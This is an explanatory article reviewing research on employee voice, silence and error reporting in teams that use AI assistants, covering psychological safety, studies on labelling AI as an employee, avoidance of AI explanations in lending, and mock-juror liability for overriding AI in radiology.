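# How AI assistants in teams affect speaking up and error reporting

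## Why people speak up or stay silent about problems at work

Speaking up at work means raising a problem, doubt or idea with someone who could act on it. Organisational psychologists call this employee voice, and they call knowingly withholding such things employee silence. They have studied both for decades because teams miss chances to catch mistakes when members keep quiet. In many teams, AI systems now draft reports, propose diagnoses or comment in the group chat. People may find it easier or harder to object, ask for a second look or admit an error when an AI has contributed to the work. Most experiments on this question date from 2025 and 2026 and take their concepts from the older research on voice.

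### Voice, silence, safety and error reports

The management scholar Elizabeth Morrison (2014) gives a standard definition of voice in *Employee Voice and Silence*. Employees engage in upward voice when they voluntarily pass suggestions, concerns or information about problems to someone higher up, and display silence when they withhold such input. The fuller wording, which Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) quote in *Human-AI teaming*, is "informal and discretionary communication" to "persons who might be able to take appropriate action". This excludes filling in a compulsory form, which is not discretionary, and grumbling to a friend in another department who cannot act on the problem.

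Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "voice". In *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later*, Morrison (2023) reviewed 158 papers and limited the review to upward communication, excluding remarks made only to peers and whistleblowing to outsiders. A slightly broader definition makes more sense for teams that work with AI, because the person who can correct a faulty AI draft is often a colleague of the same rank.

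People can stay silent only about problems they have noticed. When an accountant says nothing about a wrong total in a meeting, the others there can't tell whether the accountant missed the error or noticed it and kept quiet.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisational learning at Harvard, defined psychological safety in 1999 as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking" (quoted in Mohiya, 2026, *Breaking the silence*). These risks are small and social, such as asking a basic question, admitting a slip or telling a senior colleague that a plan has a flaw. Trust concerns whether I give others the benefit of the doubt, while psychological safety concerns whether I expect them to give it to me (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017, *Psychological Safety*). Researchers measure this belief with questionnaires, so a high score does not show that anybody has spoken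 up.

Error reporting means telling colleagues, a manager or a formal system about a mistake, whoever made it. The mistake can be a near miss, meaning that someone caught it before it did harm. Error reporting overlaps with voice, but some reporting is compulsory, and voice is often about issues other than mistakes.

### Danger and futility

People who notice a problem at work and wonder whether to mention it judge whether speaking up could make them look foolish, annoy someone or hurt their prospects, and whether it would change anything. Mohiya traces these two judgements to Morrison and Milliken, who argued that silence becomes widespread in an organisation once people share the belief that raising concerns is either dangerous or pointless.

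People can fear speaking up even when their boss isn't tyrannical. Bienefeld and colleagues, writing about hospital teams, list embarrassment, doubt about one's own knowledge, conflict with colleagues and the fear of seeming a poor team player as reasons for silence. The belief that speaking up won't change anything has had less attention, but it may be a more common reason. *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, cites some evidence that apathy keeps more people quiet than fear does.

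These two judgements turn out to do different work. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled earlier studies and found that voice and silence correlate at only −.15, which is close to independence. That sounds impossible, since on any single issue a person either speaks or does not. Over many issues and several months, though, an employee can make a stream of suggestions about the rota and still sit on the one fact that would embarrass a senior colleague. Sherf and colleagues then compared two predictors, psychological safety and perceived impact (the belief that speaking up will change something), using 162 papers:

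| Share of the predicted variance | In voice | In silence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived impact | 67% | 11% |
| Psychological safety | 28% | 85% |

The percentages are shares of only the variation that the statistical model explained, so they rank the two beliefs but don't give the size of either effect. The gap between the beliefs is still wide, with people speaking up mainly when they think it will do some good and staying silent mainly when they think speaking up will harm them. In a follow-up that surveyed employees repeatedly over six months, these beliefs predicted later voice and silence, but voice and silence did not predict later beliefs. If a manager promises that nobody will suffer for speaking up but never acts on what people say, employees have one less reason to stay silent but still lack a reason to speak.

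Whether people speak up also depends on what they have to say. Researchers separate promotive voice, which offers an idea for improvement, from prohibitive voice, which points out that something is wrong or risky. Morrison's 2014 review reports that feeling safe to speak up is more closely related to prohibitive voice, the kind that catches mistakes. People may have good reason to be cautious about pointing out problems. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice* (Chamberlin, Newton and LePine, 2017) found that people who offer ideas tend to have better job performance, while people who flag problems tend to have worse. The correlation does not show why, but one possible explanation is that bosses dislike bad news and give lower ratings to the people who bring it.

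Frazier and colleagues' meta-analysis of psychological safety combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people. It treats voice as one form of citizenship behaviour, meaning the useful things that people do beyond their job description. They estimate that citizenship behaviour in general correlates with psychological safety at .34 in countries where people tolerate uncertainty fairly well, such as the United States and China, and at .30 in countries where they tolerate it less, such as Germany and Japan. Safety therefore accounts for about a tenth of the differences between people in citizenship behaviour. Learning behaviour, which includes asking for feedback and discussing mistakes, is much more closely correlated with safety, at .60 and .77 in the same two groups.

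Even these estimates are probably too high. The two measurements came from different sources in only 13% of the correlations. In the rest, the same employee typically rated both the safety of the team and the behaviour, so a cheerful or gloomy respondent would skew both ratings in the same direction. Effects were 27% larger when the measurements shared a source and were taken at the same time than when both source and time differed. Published studies also found a stronger correlation with citizenship behaviour (.35) than unpublished ones (.26). The link is real but moderate, and most of the evidence comes from questionnaires.

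There is also less evidence than one might expect on how to raise psychological safety. In *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams*, Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues (2026) mapped 112 studies of software teams and found many recommended practices, but limited evidence that they work or that their effects last.

### The unspoken rules about challenging a superior

People often stay silent without weighing the risks and benefits of speaking up. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, argued that people carry taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or out of place, and apply them without examining whether the beliefs fit their current boss. The first of their four studies used interviews at a large corporation, where employees held back even suggestions that would plainly have helped the company. The second, a survey, checked whether the same beliefs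 were more widespread. The last two built questionnaire scales for five of the beliefs and tested whether the scales helped predict silence beyond what other measures predicted.

*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a short summary of the research, lists the five, and Agility Visual gives some of the thoughts behind them:

- **Presumed target identification.** Whoever helped to create a process will take a suggested change as a personal slight.
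- **Need for solid data or solutions.** A person with only a doubt, and no proof or remedy, should keep it to himself or herself.
- **Don't bypass the boss.** Taking a concern over the manager's head is disloyal.
- **Don't embarrass the boss in public.** The manager should hear of a problem privately and in advance, never for the first time in front of the group.
- **Negative consequences.** People who speak up pay for it later.

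Each rule makes some sense, which is presumably how people learned it, but they also follow it where it doesn't fit. A new manager who sincerely wants to hear about problems still has staff who learned the rules under someone else, and saying "my door is always open" does little to change a belief that employees have never put into words. The second rule makes it especially hard to catch errors, because people who suspect a problem early have little data.

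The evidence is less clear on how far the rules govern people's behaviour, as opposed to their accounts of it. In a later test, *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, four of the five rules predicted how much employees said they spoke up, the exception being the rule against embarrassing the boss in public. When supervisors rated how much employees spoke up, that rule was the only one that predicted the ratings on its own. Perhaps supervisors mainly notice what happens in front of other people. Whatever the explanation, the difference is a reason not to treat a self-rating as a record of what somebody said.

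### Edmondson's hospital units

Edmondson had encountered the measurement problem much earlier, in a study whose result looked wrong. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she studied eight units in two urban teaching hospitals, expecting units with better leadership and better working relationships to make fewer medication errors. Trained medical investigators, working separately from her, counted errors for six months by reading patients' charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They included both errors that had harmed a patient and errors that could have, and the rates ranged from 2.3 per thousand patient days in one unit to 23.7 in another. Meanwhile, 159 nurses, physicians and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

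The better units had higher rates of detected errors. These rates correlated at .74 with members' ratings of the nurse manager's coaching, .74 with the quality of relationships and .76 with how well members thought the unit performed. Near misses followed the same pattern. The correlation became slightly stronger after adjusting for severity of illness, which suggests that the higher rates were not due to better units receiving sicker patients.

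Edmondson concluded that the investigators' counts reflected both how many errors a unit made and how willing its members were to reveal them. Some of the data favour this reading. Errors that came to light only because somebody volunteered them correlated at .79 with the manager's coaching. Errors that also showed up in the charts, and so could be found without anyone volunteering them, correlated at .31, which is indistinguishable from chance with eight units. Adverse reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to the team ratings that Edmondson tested. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey answers, spent time in each unit and ranked the eight by how openly people talked about mistakes. That ranking matched the error rates closely, with one unit out of place.

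The differences depended more on the ward and its manager than on the hospital. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient described feeling "on trial". Another felt like "a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. The manager of the most open unit thought a non-punitive atmosphere was essential.

The study covered only eight units, and the result for the survey's measure of willingness to report was in the expected direction (.55) but not statistically significant. Edmondson also concedes that a study like this can't separate actual errors from detected ones, so the open units may have made fewer errors than the others, as many, or more. The narrower finding that a low count of reported errors is weak evidence of good work has held up.

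In a hypothetical example, one team makes 20 errors in a quarter and reports 16 of them (80%), while another makes 30 and reports 9 (30%). Ranked by reported errors, the first team looks worse, even though it made fewer errors.

| | Open team | Fearful team |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 30 |
| Share reported | 80% | 30% |
| Reports filed | 16 | 9 |
| Errors that go unreported | 4 | 21 |

A director who sees only the report counts, 16 and 9, will send help to the wrong team. The number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share reported, so the team that makes fewer errors looks worse whenever the teams differ proportionally more in the share they report than in the errors they make. Here the more careful team reports 2.7 times as large a share of its errors, while the other team makes 1.5 times as many errors.

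The same ambiguity affects any before-and-after comparison of error reports, including one made when a team starts using AI. Suppose the open team adopts an AI assistant and its reports fall from 16 a quarter to 9. If its members still report 80% of their errors, they now make about 11, and the assistant is a success. If they still make 20 errors, they now report only 45% of them, and reporting has become much worse. Telling these cases apart requires an independent count of errors, like the one the investigators made from patients' charts.

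### From noticing to correction

Edmondson's paper opens with a patient recovering from heart surgery. A bag of lidocaine, which steadies the heart's rhythm, was hanging in place of heparin, which prevents clots. An evening nurse found the mistake during a check more than 24 hours after the patient arrived. By then, at least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient's care.

A team corrects a mistake like this one only if somebody notices it, feels responsible for it and says so, and then somebody listens and the team acts. Each step depends on the one before, so the share of mistakes that a team corrects is the product of the success rates at all five. Psychological safety mostly affects whether people speak up, so it cannot help with the lidocaine until somebody has read the label.

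Felt responsibility, the second step, is less well known than safety but arguably deserves equal attention. Chamberlin and colleagues found it to be one of the dominant predictors of voice, and people are more likely to mention a problem they see as theirs to deal with. That sense of ownership can also reduce reporting. Edmondson and Anita Tucker, a specialist in operations management, observed 26 nurses in nine hospitals and saw nearly one failure per nurse per hour, mostly missing supplies or information and occasionally an error. The nurse fixed the immediate problem and carried on in 93% of cases, and told someone who might have dealt with the cause in only 7%, even on a generous count. The nurses were skilled and committed, but they were short of time and worked in a profession where people admire coping alone and think it rude to bother a busy colleague. Fear does not seem to have been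 the main obstacle.

Whether a warning leads to action depends on who receives it. Burris and colleagues (2022) argue that people speak up largely to get something fixed, so they benefit only if the listener can get it fixed. In their first field study, the listener's rank and competence both changed how speaking up related to the speaker's own performance. An employee who has seen two warnings go unaddressed may also decide that speaking up is futile and not offer another.

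### Where an AI teammate comes in

An AI teammate is an AI system that contributes to a team's shared work or discussion, whether the organisation calls it a tool, an assistant or an employee. Bienefeld and colleagues define a team with AI teammates as two or more people and one or more AI agents that depend on one another in their workflow and outcomes and contribute to shared goals. An AI agent can meet this definition without conversing. The one in their study was a ventilator that adjusts a patient's breathing support automatically, which doctors and nurses used to do.

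Such a system could affect all five steps, for better or worse. At the noticing step, an AI can check every line of a document at an hour when no person would, but it can also produce errors in clean, confident prose that a tired reader may not spot. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also acts at this step. It differs from silence because a person who never doubted the AI's figure has no concern to withhold, so making the team feel safer will not bring the error to light. It may also become unclear who is responsible for checking, if each member assumes that the AI, or whoever prompted it, has already done it.

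The usual rules about speaking up could apply in odd ways when the concern is about an AI assistant. People don't expect the assistant to hold a grudge, but the manager who chose it might resent the criticism. The rule that people need solid data before they speak up is also harder to satisfy, because a suspicion without evidence looks weaker than usual beside an answer that comes with reasons and references.

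Some evidence points to an effect in the other direction. Bienefeld and colleagues put 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses into 45 teams, gave each team a simulated patient in danger of dying, and coded from video each time someone contradicted what the others were saying or doing. In the better-performing half of the teams, people spoke up far more often than chance would predict immediately after taking information from the ventilator (z = 5.09, where values beyond ±1.96 count as significant), and less often than chance after taking it from a colleague (z = −2.06). In the weaker half, information from the ventilator made no reliable difference. The researchers had suggested beforehand that a person who speaks on behalf of a machine has less face to lose. The results fit that explanation, but the study recorded only the order of events, and good teams may simply have known what to do with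 a reading. It also tested people who used a machine's data to challenge one another, not people who challenged the machine itself.

People can also raise a concern with an AI teammate, which makes the last two steps uncertain. Telling a chatbot that it has made a mistake is voice in Morrison's sense only if the message reaches someone who can act on it, even though it feels like speaking up. Otherwise it resembles the nurses' quick fixes, because the user gets a better answer but a colleague who asks the same question later may get the original mistake.

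## Who feels responsible for checking an AI's work

When an AI system drafts a budget and a manager approves it, the manager is formally responsible for the figures but may not feel responsible for them. This matters because people are more likely to raise problems they see as theirs to deal with. Some organisations complicate this further by giving the AI a name, a job title and a place among the staff.

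*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow chart. Emma Wiles works at Boston University, and her three co-authors work at a research institute of the Boston Consulting Group. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI employee, Heath Ledger, that has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It matches a finance department's invoices to purchase orders and recommends whether to pay them, but a human manager must approve any payment.

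In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the worry by comparing AI to a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in their spreadsheet think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might think Steve did. Unlike a human employee, an AI can't lose a bonus or a job over a mistake. Wiles and colleagues call the result an "accountability wedge": people may feel the AI is responsible, while the organisation can only hold humans to account.

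### Identical documents with three supposed authors

To test whether the label changes how people check, the researchers invited the same managers back about a week after the survey. Of the 857 who took part, 44 failed an attention check, leaving 813. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Everyone in a field received the same documents, and only the introduction varied. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The third read the same about Alex, a human employee.

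The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are errors, and recall is the share of all the errors that the reviewer flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly. Precision is 0.70, recall is 0.35 and F1 is 0.47. A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall but very low precision, so F1 would be low. F1 would also be low for a manager who flagged only one obvious error, because recall would be very low despite perfect precision.

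The researchers also measured escalation, meaning a request for someone else to review the documents again. When asking carried no penalty, 98% of the comparison group asked, which revealed little about their judgement, so a second version added stakes. Managers who asked for another review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who didn't ask kept the tickets they had. With these stakes, 45% asked. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, their organisation's leaders and others.

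The first two measures record behaviour, and the third records an opinion. Flagging errors while alone at a screen mostly shows what a person notices. Escalation is closer to speaking up, because a manager who asks for a second reviewer admits that the first review may have been poor. Here, though, no boss or colleague would learn of it.

### No average effect, and a large one in some firms

Across all 813 managers, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. F1 averaged 0.48 in the AI-tool group. In the AI-employee group, F1 was less than 0.01 lower, and escalation was 2 or 3 percentage points higher, which is well within the range expected by chance.

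The label did seem to matter to managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their org charts. The table gives the average in the AI-tool group and the change when the drafts supposedly came from ALEX-3.

| | Firms without AI on the chart: AI tool | Change with ALEX-3 | Firms with AI on the chart: AI tool | Change with ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.49 | +0.015 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
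| Asked for another review, with stakes | 45% | −3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 62% | +0.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 12% | +2 points | 19% | +8 points |

Wiles and colleagues suggest that the term "AI employee" is meaningful only where the organisation has made the category official, and that it sounds like marketing elsewhere. Even in firms that list AI on their organisation charts, managers kept about 42% of the responsibility for themselves and gave about 27% to the AI, ALEX-3.

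Managers who believed that a person named Alex had written the drafts assigned about 35% of the responsibility to their team, which presumably included Alex, and 56% to themselves. It is therefore normal for managers to share blame with whoever wrote the draft. But among managers at firms with AI on the org chart, believing that Alex was human did not lead to the same drop in checking or rise in escalation, so the word "employee" can't explain the result by itself.

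Some of the extra escalation was sensible. In these firms, managers who thought a tool had written the drafts caught only 37% of the errors on average, so asking for help would usually have earned them tickets. The ALEX-3 label raised the share of managers whose choice matched the quality of their own review by about 17 points. Managers who saw the label checked less well but were better at asking for help when they needed it. These figures don't show whether a second reviewer makes up for a weaker first check.

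### How much weight the subgroup result can bear

The draft doesn't report how many managers in the experiment worked at firms with AI on the org chart. If the share was 23%, as in the survey, about 187 of the 813 managers did, or roughly 60 for each supposed author. The F1 results include only the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents, which would leave about 55 per group.

The graphs in the draft show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones and so exclude zero more easily. The key test is whether the label's effect differs between firms with and without AI on the chart. For F1, the difference is −0.084, with a 95% interval of about −0.16 to −0.01. For escalation, it is 25 points, with an interval of about 8 to 42. The difference in responsibility assigned to oneself is −10 points, but its 95% interval runs from −20 to just above zero. The interval for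 responsibility assigned to the AI also includes zero. The escalation result is the strongest of the four, while the change in felt responsibility, which is supposed to explain the rest, is among the weakest.

Firms also chose whether to put AI on their charts, and those that did were larger and more often in technology or financial services. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or working at a firm with more than 1,000 employees could explain the pattern, and none of them reproduced it. But one result from those checks complicates their explanation, because in firms with fewer than 1,000 employees the label moved 5.5 points of responsibility to the AI, a clearly significant shift, whether or not AI was on the chart. Perhaps the label shifts some blame to the AI more readily than it changes how people check the AI's work.

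The introductions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. ALEX-3 had supposedly been on the team for six months and had done the drafting. A reviewer might check less carefully because of the longer track record, or because someone else wrote the draft, even if nobody had called the AI an employee.

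Much of the publicity left out these limits. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers identified "18% fewer errors" when the AI was framed as an employee, without mentioning the subgroup. Fortune (2026) also presented the decline as a general result. A summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who include the study's team, lists lower review quality and less individual accountability as findings but omits the null average effect. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research group, Krass says that the overall differences were statistically insignificant. But Krass also says that managers were most careful with human work, although F1 in the full sample was practically the same for the human employee and the AI tool.

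A figure of 16% also circulates, for instance in HRD's article, which applies it only to managers whose organisations list AI agents on their charts. It comes from the F1 score, which fell by 0.069 from 0.44. Recall fits the phrase "fewer errors" better, since it measures only the share of errors caught. It fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%. The 18% figure is close to this but doesn't exactly match the numbers in the March 2026 draft, so it may come from a slightly different analysis. Both percentages describe the same modest drop, from catching 37 errors in 100 to catching 30.

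That draft is marked "preliminary" on its first page. It dates the fieldwork to January 2025, which is probably a mistake for 2026, because Wiles first came across the practice in October, according to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026).

### Choosing not to know

The managers in that experiment had nothing to gain from missing an error. In other jobs, people benefit from not looking too closely at an AI's advice. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested how people behave when they have that incentive. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided how to allocate a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed applicants. An AI had rated one applicant low risk and the other high risk. Many participants could choose whether to see the ratings and, separately, whether to see an explanation for them.

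Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Some participants earned a fixed 50 cents, while others earned a dollar if the borrower repaid. Those whose pay depended on repayment were more eager to see the ratings but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper.

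The explanation could reveal that the AI had rated an applicant as riskier because of race or gender. Someone who knew this would have to either give up the safer choice or knowingly profit from discrimination. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference between the two pay schemes almost disappeared, so people were not skipping the explanation just to avoid extra reading. Participants who learned that race and gender had raised the risk rating were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards an equal split of the loan.

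The participants had an incentive not to check the AI's work, so they avoided finding problems they might feel obliged to mention. Their behaviour therefore differs from staying silent about a known problem, and it isn't quite automation bias either. A workplace that rewards people for following an AI's recommendations could have the same effect, even if nobody discourages complaints.

Not knowing that an AI was biased did not protect decision-makers from blame. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) describes a preregistered design in which participants could pay one cent to take a dollar off another participant's bonus. They made this choice for a decision-maker who knew that the AI used race, one who did not know, and one who had declined to find out. According to Altiorem's summary, the penalty for profiting from a biased recommendation was 13.3% of earnings, and it was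 51% higher for people who had chosen not to know.

A second experiment suggests that people can also neglect explanations when they have no motive to avoid them. An AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the rating. They were then told that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because a rating caused by the gap was probably wrong. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan walked them through this reasoning. At work, a colleague who knows why a figure looks odd may be the only person able to correct the AI, but may not think to ask whether the AI's answer depends on that figure.

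Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the bank's process encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically. But in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that it costs organisations more to motivate people to oversee an AI that rarely fails. In a hypothetical case, an employer pays a bonus only for errors found, and each check takes effort the employee values at $1. A bonus of $10 per error is enough to make checking worthwhile if one document in 10 has an error, but the bonus has to be $1,000 if only one in 1,000 does.

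### Blame for overriding an AI

Even people who check carefully and disagree with the AI have to consider what happens if they turn out to be wrong. Radiology has some of the clearest evidence on this. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and faced a lawsuit. The researchers varied whether an AI had also read the scan, what it found and whether jurors learned its error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of jurors who sided with the patient:

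| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

An AI that had made the same mistake did not reliably protect the radiologist. The fall from 56.3% to 50.0% in the brain-bleed case could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). When the AI had found the bleed, the radiologist fared considerably worse (p = 0.01), although the error and the harm to the patient were the same. Jurors were more forgiving of the missed bleed when they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, presumably because ignoring such an alarm seems less careless.

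A radiologist who thinks an alarm is false therefore has a legal reason to go along with it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that if a radiologist disagrees with the AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird adds that this caution causes unnecessary scans and worry for patients.

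The order of work also affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, used the brain-bleed case again. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist disagreed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Jurors may have seen the extra reading as evidence of independent judgement, even though the radiologist made the same mistake both times.

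Rejecting advice also tends to look worse when the AI recommends a treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) studied this with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

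Tacconelli and colleagues stress that rejecting standard advice made the doctor look less reasonable, while accepting and rejecting non-standard advice came out about equal. But a doctor who rejects standard advice departs from both the AI and normal practice, so that comparison mixes two possible faults. Sorting the results by the dose that the patient received separates them:

| Dose given and AI's advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
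|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard dose, AI agreed | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, AI disagreed | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the third mean for physicians, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

For a given dose, the doctor's average rating for reasonableness was always higher when the AI had agreed, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. The differences were small, at most 0.76 on a seven-point scale, and every average was above the midpoint. Participants also judged written stories quickly, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation. Still, even a doctor who gave the standard treatment got lower ratings for rejecting an AI's advice.

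Doctors don't necessarily share this view of the AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists about a tool that detects brain bleeds, only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. About half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and just two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which compares workplace AI in healthcare, finance and management, treats evaluating and overriding an AI's output as part of what clinicians are expected to do. In some of the management jobs it covers, organisations expected staff to follow the AI's recommendation and justify any departure from it. The mock jurors seem to have judged radiologists by a standard closer to the one in those management jobs.

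### Easier to mention or easier to disown

Being able to blame an AI could make mistakes easier to talk about. Krass reports an interview in which a manager, whose organisation has named an AI agent Kevin, told researchers that people there discuss its errors by saying "Kevin made a mistake." No colleague loses face when somebody says this in a meeting, which is better than nobody mentioning the error at all.

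However, when an AI mistake gets past a reviewer, the AI has produced something wrong and a person has approved it. "Kevin made a mistake" describes only the first failure. A team that hears only about that one will correct Kevin's instructions and leave the weak review as it was. Another manager whom Wiles and colleagues interviewed said of such errors that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". People who believe this have little to be ashamed of, but also little reason to say that they skimmed the document. Blaming the AI most likely makes it easier for reviewers to mention its errors, but also to deny responsibility for missing them.

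*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that observers hold people more responsible when they work with an AI, and warns that employees in fields such as lending and hiring may carry a disproportionate share of the blame when decisions go wrong. Wiles and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but their managers were judging their own responsibility rather than somebody else's, so both findings can be true at work. A manager may sincerely feel that ALEX-3 was at fault, discover that the director blames the manager, and then have good reason to keep quiet about the next error.

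It may also be hard to tell which part of a mistake was the AI's. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) reports on a multi-year field study in which employees in banking, recruitment and biotechnology rarely passed on AI outputs unchanged. An employee who admits an error in an AI text they reworked must either take all the blame or explain which sentences came from the AI.

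None of these experiments gave participants a mistake of their own to report to a boss or colleague, or put them in a discussion where contradicting the AI was socially risky. The effect on error reporting is therefore inferred from how people check work, how they assign responsibility and how others judge them. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* recommends psychologically safe channels for reporting near misses that involve AI, where responsibility is treated as shared and the aim is to diagnose the problem. To capture both failures, a report form would need to cover what the AI got wrong and how the person checking it missed the error.

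## Disagreeing with an AI in front of colleagues

If a team starts a meeting about choosing a supplier by putting an AI's recommendation on the screen, anyone who prefers a different supplier has to argue against it instead of just naming their choice. An AI's answer can also distract people from their own ideas. *When Teams Embrace AI* (2025) describes design workshops where people wrote prompts for an image generator together. They concentrated on improving its pictures and put less effort into developing ideas with one another.

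Suppose the buyer, the engineer and the accountant on this team all preferred a different supplier from the AI's choice, yet none of them objects. The buyer has read the AI's reasons and changed her mind. The engineer still has doubts but suspects he has missed something. The accountant is sure the AI is wrong but expects the boss to side with it. To the meeting's chair, all three seem to agree. Strictly speaking, only the engineer and the accountant are silent, because the buyer no longer has a concern to withhold.

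A promise that nobody will suffer for objecting might help the accountant, but the engineer needs to hear that a half-formed doubt is worth mentioning.

### Convinced or just going along

Social psychologists have made a similar distinction since the 1950s. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) summarises Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between informational influence, where people treat others' judgements as evidence and may change their own beliefs, and normative influence, where people want the group's acceptance and fear its rejection. Normative influence is stronger when others are watching. The buyer is an example of informational influence, and the accountant is an example of normative influence.

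The engineer is harder to classify because he hasn't adopted the AI's view but has lost some faith in his own. *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team* (Seth and Edmondson, 2026) argues that an AI's errors undermine people's confidence in both its output and their own judgement. This may be because people who have accepted a wrong answer learn that they can't always spot one.

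In *Exploring the Antecedents and Consequences of AI-Induced Silence*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) propose the term "AI-induced silence" for "reduced expressive engagement" when the output of generative AI enters a team's discussion. They expect three things to increase it: worry about how others will judge a remark, a climate of silence in the team, and "cognitive congruence", which presumably means that the AI's output matches what people already think. They also expect these effects to be stronger where people have "domesticated" the AI, or made it a routine part of their work. They propose that AI-induced silence makes people less willing to share knowledge and more apathetic about the task.

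The study surveys professionals who have taken part in discussions supported by generative AI. Its abstract gives these hypotheses but no results, so AI-induced silence is only a proposal so far. The definition is also broader than the usual meaning of silence. People whose views match the AI's output may say less because they have nothing to add, and a measure of how much people talk would not distinguish them from the accountant.

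### Comparing what people say with what they write

Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking people for a private answer as well as a public one. If someone's private answer has moved towards the AI's, they were persuaded. If they agreed aloud but their private answer hasn't moved, they were hiding their disagreement.

The model for such experiments is Solomon Asch's 1951 study, in which volunteers answered easy questions about the lengths of lines after hearing other people, secretly working for Asch, give the same wrong answer. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), volunteers who wrote their answers without interacting with anyone made errors less than 0.7% of the time. The error rate was 2.8% when one person gave the wrong answer, 12.8% when two did and 33.3% when three did, and larger majorities had no greater effect. Most of the pressure therefore came from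 being alone against several people rather than against one.

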